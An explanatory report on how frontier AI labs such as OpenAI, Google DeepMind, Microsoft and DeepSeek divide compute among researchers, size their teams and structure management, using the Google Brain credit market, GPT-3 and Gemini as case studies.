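# Compute per researcher, team size and management in frontier AI labs

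## Compute per researcher: what it measures and why labs raise it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Their two main inputs are researchers and compute, which is the processing work that AI chips do and can be measured in operations, chip-hours or money. Some labs now give very large amounts of compute to a small number of researchers, with few managers above them, an arrangement usually referred to as "compute per researcher". Their leaders argue that it produces better research sooner.

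Compute per researcher is a lab's compute divided by its number of researchers. Labs rarely publish either figure, and the ratio means little until it is clear which compute and which people are counted.

### Where a lab's compute goes

A lab uses some of its chips for inference, which means running a trained model, either for customers or for the lab's own AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction). It uses others for training runs, each of which is one complete process of fitting a model to data. The final run behind a released model may occupy thousands of chips for months. Before that run, the lab does experiments, which include testing ideas in smaller runs, generating artificial training data, and training whole models that nobody outside the lab sees. Research compute is the compute used for these experiments. It excludes the final run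 and serving users.

Experiments take most of the research and development budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of the models it released. Using accounts that two smaller Chinese companies disclosed when they went public in January 2026, they estimated that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without one family of models, whose training cost they had to estimate very roughly. They also measured spending rather than operations, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Even so, final runs are a clear minority of the estimated spending at all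 three companies.

Inference competes with research for the same chips. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, though R&D had taken more in 2024, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic used a larger share for research. Its October 2026 share prospectus reports compute costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion for serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

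A lab has to make that split and then divide the research share among projects. The rule or person that decides which projects get chips is the lab's compute allocation. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it divides it. It does disclose that customers want more than it can supply, so a chip used for an experiment could often have earned money instead. On the half-year averages, each dollar of serving compute brought in nearly $7 of revenue. Some inference also runs on cloud partners' machines, which a lab may lack the control to switch to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

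### Counting researchers and counting chips

Compute per researcher is a lab's research compute divided by the number of people who direct experiments with it. The result depends heavily on which chips and people are counted. A hypothetical lab might have 1,000 employees, including 300 in its research division, 60 of whom decide which experiments to run. On an average day, it uses 100,000 chips: 50,000 for inference, 10,000 for a final training run and 40,000 for experiments. Under the definition above, it has about 667 chips per researcher, while dividing all its chips by all its employees would give 100.

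| Chips per person | All 1,000 employees | Research division (300) | People who direct experiments (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute (100,000 chips) | 100 | 333 | 1,667 |
| Experiments and final runs (50,000) | 50 | 167 | 833 |
| Experiments only (40,000) | 40 | 133 | 667 |

The definition gives 667 chips per researcher. A recruiter could quote 1,667 and a sceptic 40, and both would have calculated correctly. The lab could also double its figure to 1,333 by moving thirty of the sixty researchers to an engineering department, without adding any chips. The average also hides differences between researchers. If five people on a flagship project control half the experimental chips, they have 4,000 each while the other 55 have about 364. A researcher who joins because of the average may therefore get far fewer chips than expected.

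### The case for few people

With a fixed stock of chips, twice as many researchers means half as much compute for each. A researcher with more chips can test more ideas at once and at a larger scale. Larger tests matter because some innovations bring larger gains as training compute grows, and a researcher who can run only small tests may discard them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

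Tülu 3, a project of the Allen Institute for AI, is a modest-scale example. It was a post-training project, meaning that it took models already trained on a mass of text and trained them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nathan Lambert, who worked on it, described the staffing and the chips in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. A team of twenty-odd authors kept between 100 and 600 chips running for four to five months, or at most 30 chips per person, and evaluated about 1,000 versions of models. At least 80% of the experiments used a small model and took less than a day on 8 or 32 chips. Most of the rest used a model nearly nine times larger and took two or three days on 32 or 64 chips. Only a handful used the full-size model, on 256 chips. Lambert names compute as the biggest bottleneck on such projects. He puts people second, particularly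 those willing to work persistently on data experiments, and thinks that more people can often speed up the exploration.

Spending figures support this. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. When compute costs two or three times as much as staff, a lab that hires without buying more chips mostly leaves researchers waiting for compute. How much the lab loses depends on how easily compute can substitute for researchers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

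Labs also use compute to recruit. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) reported in *Meta Superintelligence* that Meta's pitch to recruits included "unrivaled compute per researcher" and offers that typically came to $200 million over four years. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has also talked publicly about compute per researcher. Labs hope such offers will buy them "talent density", their term for the share of a team that is exceptionally able. The effect of compute per researcher is hard to test because the labs with the most compute also tend to pay the most. According to Epoch AI's figures, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. If a small, well-equipped team does well, the reason may be the chips, the pay, or the people whom the pay attracted.

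### Pairs, layers and Brooks's law

The rest of the case for small teams is about coordination. Each person in a group of *n* can pair up with *n* − 1 others. Adding those up counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Growing from 50 people to 500 therefore raises the number of possible pairs about a hundredfold, from 1,225 to 124,750.

No organisation uses every possible pairing of its people, and managers are a large part of the reason. If 500 people are split into fifty teams of ten, with everyone talking freely inside their team and the fifty team leads also talking to one another, there are 2,250 pairs within teams and 1,225 among the leads. The total of 3,475 is under 3% of the pairs possible among 500 people. The drawback is that a finding in one team reaches another only through two leads, either of whom may be busy or may fail to see why it matters.

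Each level of managers between a researcher and the head of the organisation is a management layer, and the number of people who report directly to one manager is that manager's span of control. With a span of ten, 500 researchers need 50 managers and five senior managers above them, which makes two layers. With a span of 25, they need 20 managers in one layer. A flat organisation has few layers and therefore wide spans. It needs fewer managers, but each has less time for any one person's work.

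In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the classic warning that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from the people already doing the work, each arrival adds lines of communication, and some tasks cannot be split. Brooks admitted that this rule was a gross simplification. It applies to late projects, not to hiring in general, and the same book holds that a small, sharp team is too slow for the largest systems.

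Part of this applies to AI. A final training run is much like Brooks's late project, since it yields one product and nearly every decision about it affects the others. Experiments are less like it, because ten people can test ten ideas on ten sets of chips and hardly need to talk until the results are in.

### What managers do in a training organisation

Lambert makes much the same distinction. He says a lab can enlarge its teams wherever they don't have to design things together, as in collecting data, building evaluations and making most product decisions. It is harder to add people to the group that makes the final choices of architecture and data for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. A lab makes only a few pretraining runs a year and every proposed improvement has to fit into one of them, so the group that chooses among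 the improvements cannot usefully grow. Post-training is less constrained because improvements can be added more or less continuously. Interconnects reports that in the most effective companies, the core modelling teams stay small while the rest of the company grows. Long-term research happens outside those teams because they think only one or two models ahead.

His list of ways to fail is mostly about people. Teams push their way into the flagship project to have a share in it. Managers put somebody's work into the model so that the person has a contribution to show. So many people are "doing stuff" that the direction gets lost. Senior directors hold up a release until it meets a target of their own, or leaders impose a technical choice that the experiments do not support. The people who train the next model are the first to know what it can do, and each of these habits makes it harder for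 that knowledge to reach those above them.

So a good manager here spends less time supervising than choosing which improvements go into the run and keeping the team on one goal for months while the rest of the company wants other things. The manager also has to stay calm when runs fail, as some will. A lab that removes its managers still needs people to do this work. Patel and colleagues, for example, attribute part of the failure of Meta's Llama 4 models to competing research directions and a lack of leadership to decide between them. Some design choices went into the largest model without proper ablations, which are tests that change one component at a time to see what it contributes.

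Lambert's account is the fullest of the public sources that directly describe how these teams work, but it is an insider's judgment that nobody has tested. It rests on his own experience at a much smaller organisation and on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs. He also infers which labs have a healthy culture partly from the pace of their releases, so a lab that ships good models because it has more chips would look well managed.

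### The case against

A smaller group has fewer independent ideas. Suppose each researcher has a 1% chance of finding a particular important idea in a given year. If their chances are independent, 50 researchers have about a 40% chance that at least one of them finds it, and 500 have more than 99%. This overstates the larger group's advantage, because people who read the same papers and work in the same building tend to think of the same things. An idea is also of little use if nobody has the chips to test it. But when progress is limited mainly by knowing what to try, having fewer researchers does slow it, and more compute does not obviously make up for that.

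A small group also depends on a few individuals. Lambert grants that the best employees hold a great deal of know-how that exists nowhere else, and considers this more or less inevitable but worth reducing. Meta's offers show how much rivals will pay to hire such people away. When one member of a team of ten leaves, there may be nobody left who understands how part of the system came to be the way it is.

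Small teams may also have too little time to check their results. While OpenAI was developing GPT-4.5, its researchers measured progress on the company's private code, which they believed the model had never seen. The model seemed to be getting better at generalising. Midway through, according to Patel and colleagues, they realised that parts of the code were copies of public code and that the model was reciting them from memory. Catching a mistake like that takes someone with time to question a welcome result. On a small team in a hurry, the person who designed an experiment or a pre-release safety test may well be the only one who examines it. Having more staff doesn't guarantee better checking. Meta is a large company, but by the same account it lacked the evaluations that would have exposed a bad design choice in Llama 4.

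### Staff and compute at the main labs

Whole-company figures are the easiest to find. OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Fortune (2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to its prospectus, as cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 comes from the same prospectus, as cited in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), and the figure for its third quarter of 2026 comes from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The last column gives Epoch AI's estimates of the total compute each lab was using for research, training and inference, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

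| Lab | Staff | Compute spending | Compute in use, December 2025: median (90% range), in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 4,500 (March 2026) | about $50bn committed for 2026, roughly triple 2025 | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) |
| Anthropic | about 5,300 (September 2026) | $7.33bn (2025); $8.95bn (first half of 2026); nearly $10bn (third quarter of 2026) | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) |
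| Meta Superintelligence Labs | – | – | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | – | – | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) |

Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI are part of larger companies, so their staff numbers are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Many people at OpenAI do support work, and Epoch AI points out that people doing the same work at Google may not count as AI staff. Dividing Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 by its total headcount gives a crude figure of at least $1.1 million per employee. The true figure is higher because the headcount dates from three months after the spending.

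A lab can raise compute per employee while it grows, if it buys chips faster than it hires. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, up from $1.4 million the year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The earlier figure, combined with that year's revenue, implies roughly 2,000 staff in September 2025, so the workforce more than doubled in twelve months. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, so compute per employee rose even as thousands of people joined. Similarly, OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026 while somewhat less than doubling its staff between March and December.

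Both companies stayed at the frontier as they grew. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on an index that combines many capability tests. This is evidence against the claim that a lab must be small as a whole to lead, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the group steering the models should be small. Most people at these companies do not work on the core models, and OpenAI planned to spread its new hires across product development, engineering, research and sales. Total headcount therefore doesn't show how many people direct the large experiments, which could be forty or a thousand at a lab of 5,300.

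## Google Brain's compute market and OpenAI's bet on GPT-3

A lab can have plenty of compute per researcher and still have nobody who can start a large experiment. A well-known example is Google Brain, the research group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023. Brain's researchers had helped invent the Transformer and had access to Google's large stock of chips. Yet it was OpenAI, a much smaller company, that used the design to build GPT-3 in 2020.

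### The credit market

The usual explanation for why Google didn't make GPT-3 comes from David Luan, who joined OpenAI as roughly its thirtieth employee and ran engineering there. He then spent a year leading Google's work on large language models and helping to lead Brain. In a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he described the Brain Credit Marketplace, in which each researcher received credits to spend on chips at a price that moved with supply and demand. He said anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade "like 19 or 20" colleagues to give up their own work.

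Two other former Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, described the same system in *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in The Star. Goldie added that teammates pooled their credits and used those of whoever was asleep or on holiday. This works for jobs lasting a night or a week, but a large training run needs the chips for months.

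Suppose, for illustration, that 100 researchers share 2,000 chips and each receives 100 credits a week. If they all spend their full allowance, a chip costs 5 credits a week and each researcher can rent 20 chips. A researcher who wants to train a model on 400 chips for ten weeks would need 2,000 credits a week, which is the full allowance of the researcher and 19 colleagues. The whole run costs 20,000 credits, which would take one person almost four years to save.

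The 19 colleagues have little reason to agree. Suppose a small project on 20 chips earns the person who runs it 1 unit of recognition, and the big model would earn 40, twice as much as the 20 small projects it displaces. If the leader gets 25 units, the other 19 people share 15, or about 0.8 each, which is less than each would get from a small project. The lab therefore gets a hundred small projects and no large one, even though the large one would have been worth more. The leader could offer the others a bigger share, but a paper's author list has few prominent places. Colleagues who agree might also drop out later. If each has a 1% chance of doing so in any week, the chance that all 19 stay for ten weeks is only about 15%.

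A manager who controlled the chips could get the run done with much less disruption. Setting aside 400 chips leaves 1,600 for the other 99 researchers, or about 16 each instead of 20, so they each lose about a fifth of their compute but can keep working. To get the same result by donation, the leader would have to persuade at least 95 of the 99 to give up a fifth of their credits.

Luan thinks Google should have done something similar on a larger scale. He would have given half of Google's chips to Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, who was already talking in 2017 about models with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Luan compares a research leader to a portfolio manager, who gathers people around a few good ideas, moves resources towards whatever is working and disbands the rest. He says Google didn't work this way while he was there.

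### What OpenAI did instead

OpenAI needed to differ from Google Brain to recruit researchers. Luan recalls having to explain why anyone should join what looked like a smaller version of it. So the company chose a few large scientific results and was willing to do whatever it took to achieve them, while leaving some room for bottom-up research. It did not much care whether the methods were new. Luan helped write the paper on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, which described the model in about a paragraph, and he expected senior people in the field to hate it for its lack of novelty.

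*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every word. Training it took several thousand petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for GPT-2. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total was a few times 10²³ operations. The paper has 31 authors, so the run used roughly 100 petaflop/s-days or more per author, which is probably more than it took to train GPT-2.

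OpenAI had some evidence to support its bet on GPT-3. Brown and colleagues pointed out that language models had already grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, with improvements at each step, and that earlier work had found a smooth relation between scale and prediction error. They also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, to test the trend. They did not know whether a much larger model would also get better at picking up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but GPT-3 did.

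GPT-3 is much stronger evidence for concentrating compute than for keeping teams small. Luan describes AI research until 2017 as "you and your three best friends" writing a paper, whereas the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records one researcher's comparison of such models to particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different expertise. Some run the experiments, some build the infrastructure or the algorithms, and others look for bias, misuse and safety problems. To look for such problems in GPT-3, Brown and colleagues followed forums where people discussed misusing language models, consulted professional threat analysts, and tested which gender the model associated with 388 occupations. A project of this size can spare people for that work, which is hard for a lone researcher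 with twenty chips to do.

### How much the market explains

Luan has a stake in this account. Promoting focus had been his job at OpenAI, so his explanation for the company's success is partly praise for his own work. At the time of the interview he was running Adept, a startup that had raised over $400 million, and he argued that companies like it would beat the existing labs much as OpenAI had beaten Google. He also learned how the credit market worked only after leaving OpenAI. While his colleagues there were scaling up GPT-3, he worried every day that Shazeer would do it first.

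Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research for years, said in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that he would "somewhat agree" with Luan's explanation. But he was concerned about fragmentation beyond the credit market. Brain had its own language models, other parts of Brain and Google Research were building models that handled images as well as text, and DeepMind, then a separate lab inside the same company, was doing both. Google was splitting its chips and its best people and ideas among these efforts, and abolishing credits inside Brain would not have brought them together.

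Belief in scaling may matter more than either. Luan himself says that most labs failed to notice the field changing in 2017, and he gives much of the credit for OpenAI's conviction to Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, who kept insisting that data centres would one day cover the world. Google leaders who shared that conviction could have overridden the market for one project. Dean had allocated compute himself in earlier years. Oriol Vinyals, later a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, recalled in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that when an early project ran out of processors, he told Dean, who changed a number on an internal site and doubled the capacity. Shazeer clearly believed in scaling too, but he did not control the chips. On this reading, the market persisted because too few people with the power to suspend it thought a giant training run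 was worth the disruption.

Google's next models fit that reading fairly well. In April 2022, a few months after Luan left to start Adept, Google published PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. So the credit market can explain a delay of about two years, but not a lasting inability to build models that large. By then GPT-3 had also shown that a very large training run could succeed, so a change of mind among Google's leaders would explain the timing just as well as a change in how they allocated chips.

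A third explanation, caution about products, helps explain why Google had no ChatGPT, but not why it had no GPT-3, which began as a research result. The analysts at SemiAnalysis, quoted in Stratechery's *Nvidia’s Risky Business*, wrote that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT came out in 2022 but could not release it because Google feared for its core business. Similarly, a researcher whom Google laid off from Brain in January 2023 argued in *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023) that colleagues had been leaving because they thought Google was holding back groundbreaking research.

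The same essay credits Brain's bottom-up culture with the Transformer, Google's own AI chips and several widely used software tools. If that is right, the freedom that made a very large training run so hard to organise also produced the architecture that such a run needed. OpenAI could use the Transformer because Google had published it. A fair account of the credit market would include the research it supported as well as the projects it prevented, but nobody has tried to measure either.

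Total compute is the only explanation that looks clearly wrong, if Luan is right that Google had far more of it than OpenAI. OpenAI had an advantage because someone there had decided what to use its compute for.

### The merger and Gemini

Dean wrote a memo of about a page setting out his complaint and arguing for a single effort to train one model. In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure, to form Google DeepMind. The combined lab's main project was Gemini, which Dean named partly for the twin organisations. Shazeer, who also became one of its leaders, has said that one unified team is much better than five small, fragmented ones. Koray Kavukcuoglu, then a senior DeepMind researcher, thought that building models had changed from academic exploration to a focused operation. All three were describing a project they ran. The laid-off researcher, by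 contrast, predicted that the clash between the two cultures would cancel out any gain in efficiency.

In November 2025 the merger looked like a success. VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the top of LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Its preliminary score was 1501, against 1484 for xAI's best model. This lead was small, meaning voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 52% of the time. OpenAI nevertheless responded by declaring an internal "code red", as Google had done after ChatGPT appeared.

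Concentrating compute on Gemini left less for other research. Dai told Bloomberg that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months to make room for a large training run, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but the pool shrinks whenever a big model is training. According to Dai, people who want more than their share tend to propose short-term work that might go into the next Gemini, because leaders are more willing to approve it.

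In 2025 Dai photographed a board game, asked Gemini who was winning and found that neither Gemini nor its rivals could tell. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem and left to found a startup, Elorian. Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024 because he thought reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, was the next frontier, and he was not sure Google would pursue it. Google offered Goldie more compute to stay, but she left and says her startup has obtained about as much, without needing permission from "like 10 layers above me".

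All three now run companies that compete with Google for staff and investors, so they have good reason to make Google sound slow. Even so, their stories show a benefit of the credit market, which let a researcher with credits start a small project without convincing any manager that it was a good idea. Tom McGrath left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. He said that some researchers at the top labs work on language models because doing so brings compute and promotion, and because those who refuse may get no chips at all. This pressure discourages exploratory work, including much safety research, unless somebody senior protects its compute.

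### Google DeepMind in 2026

The lead did not last. In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a new flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and never released the model. Kavukcuoglu later said that Google "took a little bit of a step back" and put its effort into the smaller, faster Flash models instead, according to BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap*.

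Three engineers inside the lab instead blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. One said that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on coding and agents. Albergotti (2026) estimates in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that by the following August Google's models were roughly six months behind on coding. Google acknowledged that it had to improve in that area.

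If the engineers are right, Google chose the wrong direction, and merging its teams could not have prevented that. A merger gives more chips to whatever the leaders choose, and when they choose badly, there may be no other team inside the company with enough compute to prove them wrong. It is also hard to credit or blame the merged structure for much, because Google neglected coding in the summer of 2025, led the field that November and had fallen well behind by the middle of 2026, with broadly the same organisation throughout.

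The lab had other problems at the same time. Stratechery suggests that Demis Hassabis, who headed the lab, was more interested in world models, which simulate how physical surroundings change, than in text and code. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* blamed poor compute allocation and departures from the teams working on reinforcement learning. In a single week in June, Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Engineers also told Nolan about burnout from 60-hour weeks. Google had a lot of compute overall, but according to The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*, some of its researchers could not get the chips they wanted while Google Cloud was renting the same chips to outside customers.

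On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stopped running the lab day to day and became its chairman. Albergotti reported that Hassabis had been handing over his duties for at least a year. Kavukcuoglu took charge and reports directly to Pichai. To Nolan, this appeared to remove a layer between the lab and its parent company. Google said the lab would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* pointed out that Dean and Vinyals, Gemini's two technical co-leads, left the same day to start a company. SemiAnalysis put Google's chances of building a leading model again at zero.

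That was too pessimistic. Eight weeks later Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon, which it said beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, disputed by Google, that some employees had found the model lacking in internal tests. Three more Gemini 4 models had followed by November 18. Willison (2026) noted that running Argon through one large set of benchmarks cost $2,407, less than half the figure for GPT-6 Astra, although this was at an introductory price due to double in December. Google was competitive again, though Anthropic and OpenAI still held the top two places on Epoch AI's index in November.

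Google had said that Gemini 4 was already in training before the management changed, so the people who left in August had presumably shaped much of it. Kavukcuoglu's clearest contribution was to push for an early release and quick updates afterward. Some checks remained despite the faster schedule. Google first gave Argon only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, and it took part in the US government's voluntary testing before release.

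### The closing of AI Frontiers

John Langford's *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026) describes a group of about 50 people that he and some colleagues formed inside Microsoft Research in 2023. Their reason was much like Dean's. They thought that after ChatGPT, a researcher working alone was too slow and could not build baselines strong enough to show that a clever idea was worth pursuing. The new group organised larger projects without dictating all of them from the top. Compute was often a severe bottleneck, but the group produced AutoGen, a framework for coordinating AI agents, and several new training methods and model designs. It also shared its code with the rest of Microsoft Research, where Langford knew of at least four separate efforts to build much the same tools for training models.

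In early September 2026 Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, its much larger model-building division. Langford grants that the move could have made sense, since each organisation was ahead of the other in some areas. But he describes the division's leaders as committed to scaling and "aggressively not research". Most of the work there went into getting and refining data, and he could not get his group's ideas seriously considered. He left, and says that every other founding member of the group's leadership seems to have reached a similar conclusion.

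Langford concedes that returns to scale are far more predictable for a business than returns to research. As a counterexample, he offers a model design from his group that makes a model more powerful by passing information through it repeatedly. He writes that experiments at ByteDance suggest a variant might match a model twice its size. If a company spends $1 billion a year on training and running models, and such an idea has a one in ten chance of halving that cost, the expected saving is $50 million a year. That would pay 50 researchers $1 million each, before counting the cost of the chips they use. The case for keeping such a group is much stronger at the budgets of the largest labs, if the chance really is one in ten. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and Langford has an obvious stake in his own group's design.

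Langford's is also the only account of what happened inside Microsoft AI, and Microsoft's leaders may have judged the group's work less promising than he did. Still, Microsoft AI had the larger organisation and the authority to decide that Brain's researchers lacked when they wanted to train a giant model, and it used them to narrow the range of ideas it would try. Langford considered returning to Microsoft Research but decided against it, because if he could not get his work used from inside the division that builds the models, he saw little chance of doing so from outside.

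## Three small labs: DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

The effects of headcount, management layers and chip supply are hard to separate at companies as large as Google and Microsoft, and somewhat easier to separate at small labs. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a mid-2025 essay, named DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines as newcomers that claimed their main advantage was talent rather than raw compute. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, has a stake in SSI.

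DeepSeek has few people and, by frontier standards, few chips, yet it has released a series of influential models. SSI has even fewer people and a lot of money, but has released nothing. Thinking Machines has a product but has lost four of its six founders.

### How DeepSeek organises its researchers

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in China in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. In a rare interview in July 2024, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said the company's problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips to China and had never been money.

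He described a lab without departments or a hierarchy. People arrive with their own ideas, discuss them with whoever is interested, and divide up the work without anyone assigning roles. Anyone can use the training cluster at any time without approval. But when an idea looks promising, management assigns people and chips to it, which was hard to do under Google Brain's credit market.

Unrestricted access to chips works only while most researchers need few of them. If 100 researchers share 10,000 chips and a typical experiment takes 64, the cluster can run 156 experiments at once, more than one each. Two people who want 5,000 chips apiece would fill it. Someone then has to decide who gets the chips, and at DeepSeek that is presumably Liang. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4*, a second-hand summary, puts the staff at about 200, including more than 100 in research, and says the research team has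 only two levels: Liang and everyone else.

A manager who gave each of 100 people half an hour a week would spend 50 hours on it, so Liang can't be supervising them in the usual way. He seems to act more like a senior researcher who controls the budget. ChinaTalk's translation describes him reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions every day, and people in the industry told the interviewer that he knows the details better than front-line researchers. This lets the lab make technical decisions quickly, but it also makes the lab depend heavily on Liang, who has no second-in-command, according to LabIndex.

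The arrangement seems to have survived DeepSeek's success. Royle (2026), in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*, reported on a nearly four-hour discussion between Liang and his staff, and put the company's worth at the time at $60 billion. Liang said that DeepSeek set no performance targets, that assigned work should take no more than half of anyone's time, and that staff rarely worked overtime, partly because "we do very few things". According to LabIndex, another reason is that Liang thinks tired people make bad decisions and waste scarce chips.

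Nearly all of this comes from Liang himself. He also said nobody had ever written down the vision that holds the company together. Unwritten habits may suit exploratory research, but they are a weaker basis for safety testing, because a pre-release test is most useful when people have to run it even though they would rather not. ChinaTalk pointed out that DeepSeek's mission statement included curiosity about artificial general intelligence but did not mention safety.

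DeepSeek was short of chips compared with its American rivals, but not obviously short of chips per researcher. In 2024 the company acknowledged having about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, while Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that it had access to more than 50,000 of the newer Hopper chips. For 100 researchers, that is 100 older chips each or more than 500 newer ones. Both figures are crude, since the staff count is probably from a later date and some chips serve users. But even the lower figure is more than three times the Tülu 3 team's maximum of 30 chips per person.

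### One researcher's idea

DeepSeek's best-known early invention, multi-head latent attention (MLA), saves memory. When a Transformer generates text, it relates each new word to the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier word and for each of its attention "heads", which pick up different relationships. This store grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. MLA stores one short, compressed list per word, from which the model can recover what all the heads need.

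Suppose one layer of a model has 32 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers. The layer must store 8,192 numbers for every word. Replacing them with a compressed list of 576 numbers would cut storage to 7% of its former size, so the same memory could hold about fourteen times as much text. According to the introduction to Liang's interview, actual memory use is 5–13% of what the usual design needs.

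Liang said the idea came from a young researcher who had been summarising how attention designs had evolved and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months making it work. MLA went into DeepSeek V2, released in May 2024. V2 cost users about a seventieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo, and China's largest technology companies soon cut their own prices. One AI researcher told the interviewer that most companies would have lacked the confidence to approve such a project.

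A lab that can't buy more chips has a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute. Liang estimated that China's best models needed four times the compute of the world's best for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker designs and training methods, and another factor of two to learning less from their data. Closing either gap would have been worth as much as doubling the number of chips.

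But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the chip bans applied to other Chinese labs too and, according to the interviewer, most of them copied the design of Meta's Llama models. Liang credits confidence and good organisation. Compute may also be a reason. High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s, more than any other Chinese company outside the technology giants, so a DeepSeek researcher could test an unusual idea when a researcher at a rival startup perhaps could not. Liang described an idea that worked, but the number that used up months of chip time and failed is unknown.

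### What the V3 figure leaves out

DeepSeek became famous for low costs after its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model gave a training cost of $5.576 million. The company had used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and priced them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report says this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure therefore omits the months spent on MLA. It also omits salaries and the cost of buying a cluster rather than renting one.

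The excluded costs are probably much larger than the published $5.6 million. If V3's run took the same share of research and development compute as final runs did at MiniMax and Z.ai, all of that compute would have cost between $25 million and $45 million. The total could easily be higher. A cluster of 10,000 A100s running all year supplies 87.6 million chip-hours, 31 times what V3's run used, although A100s are slower than H800s. The $5.6 million figure is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently, but it is little help in estimating what it costs to run a small lab capable of doing so.

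### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek's papers also have many more authors than its image as a tiny team suggests. In April 2025, two Hoover Institution researchers counted 223 people behind its first five main papers. Hoover's June 2026 update added the V3.2 paper from December 2025 and the V4 paper from April 2026, which brought the total to 356 despite a stricter rule for whom to include. Only 31 people appear on all seven papers, the same number as wrote the GPT-3 paper.

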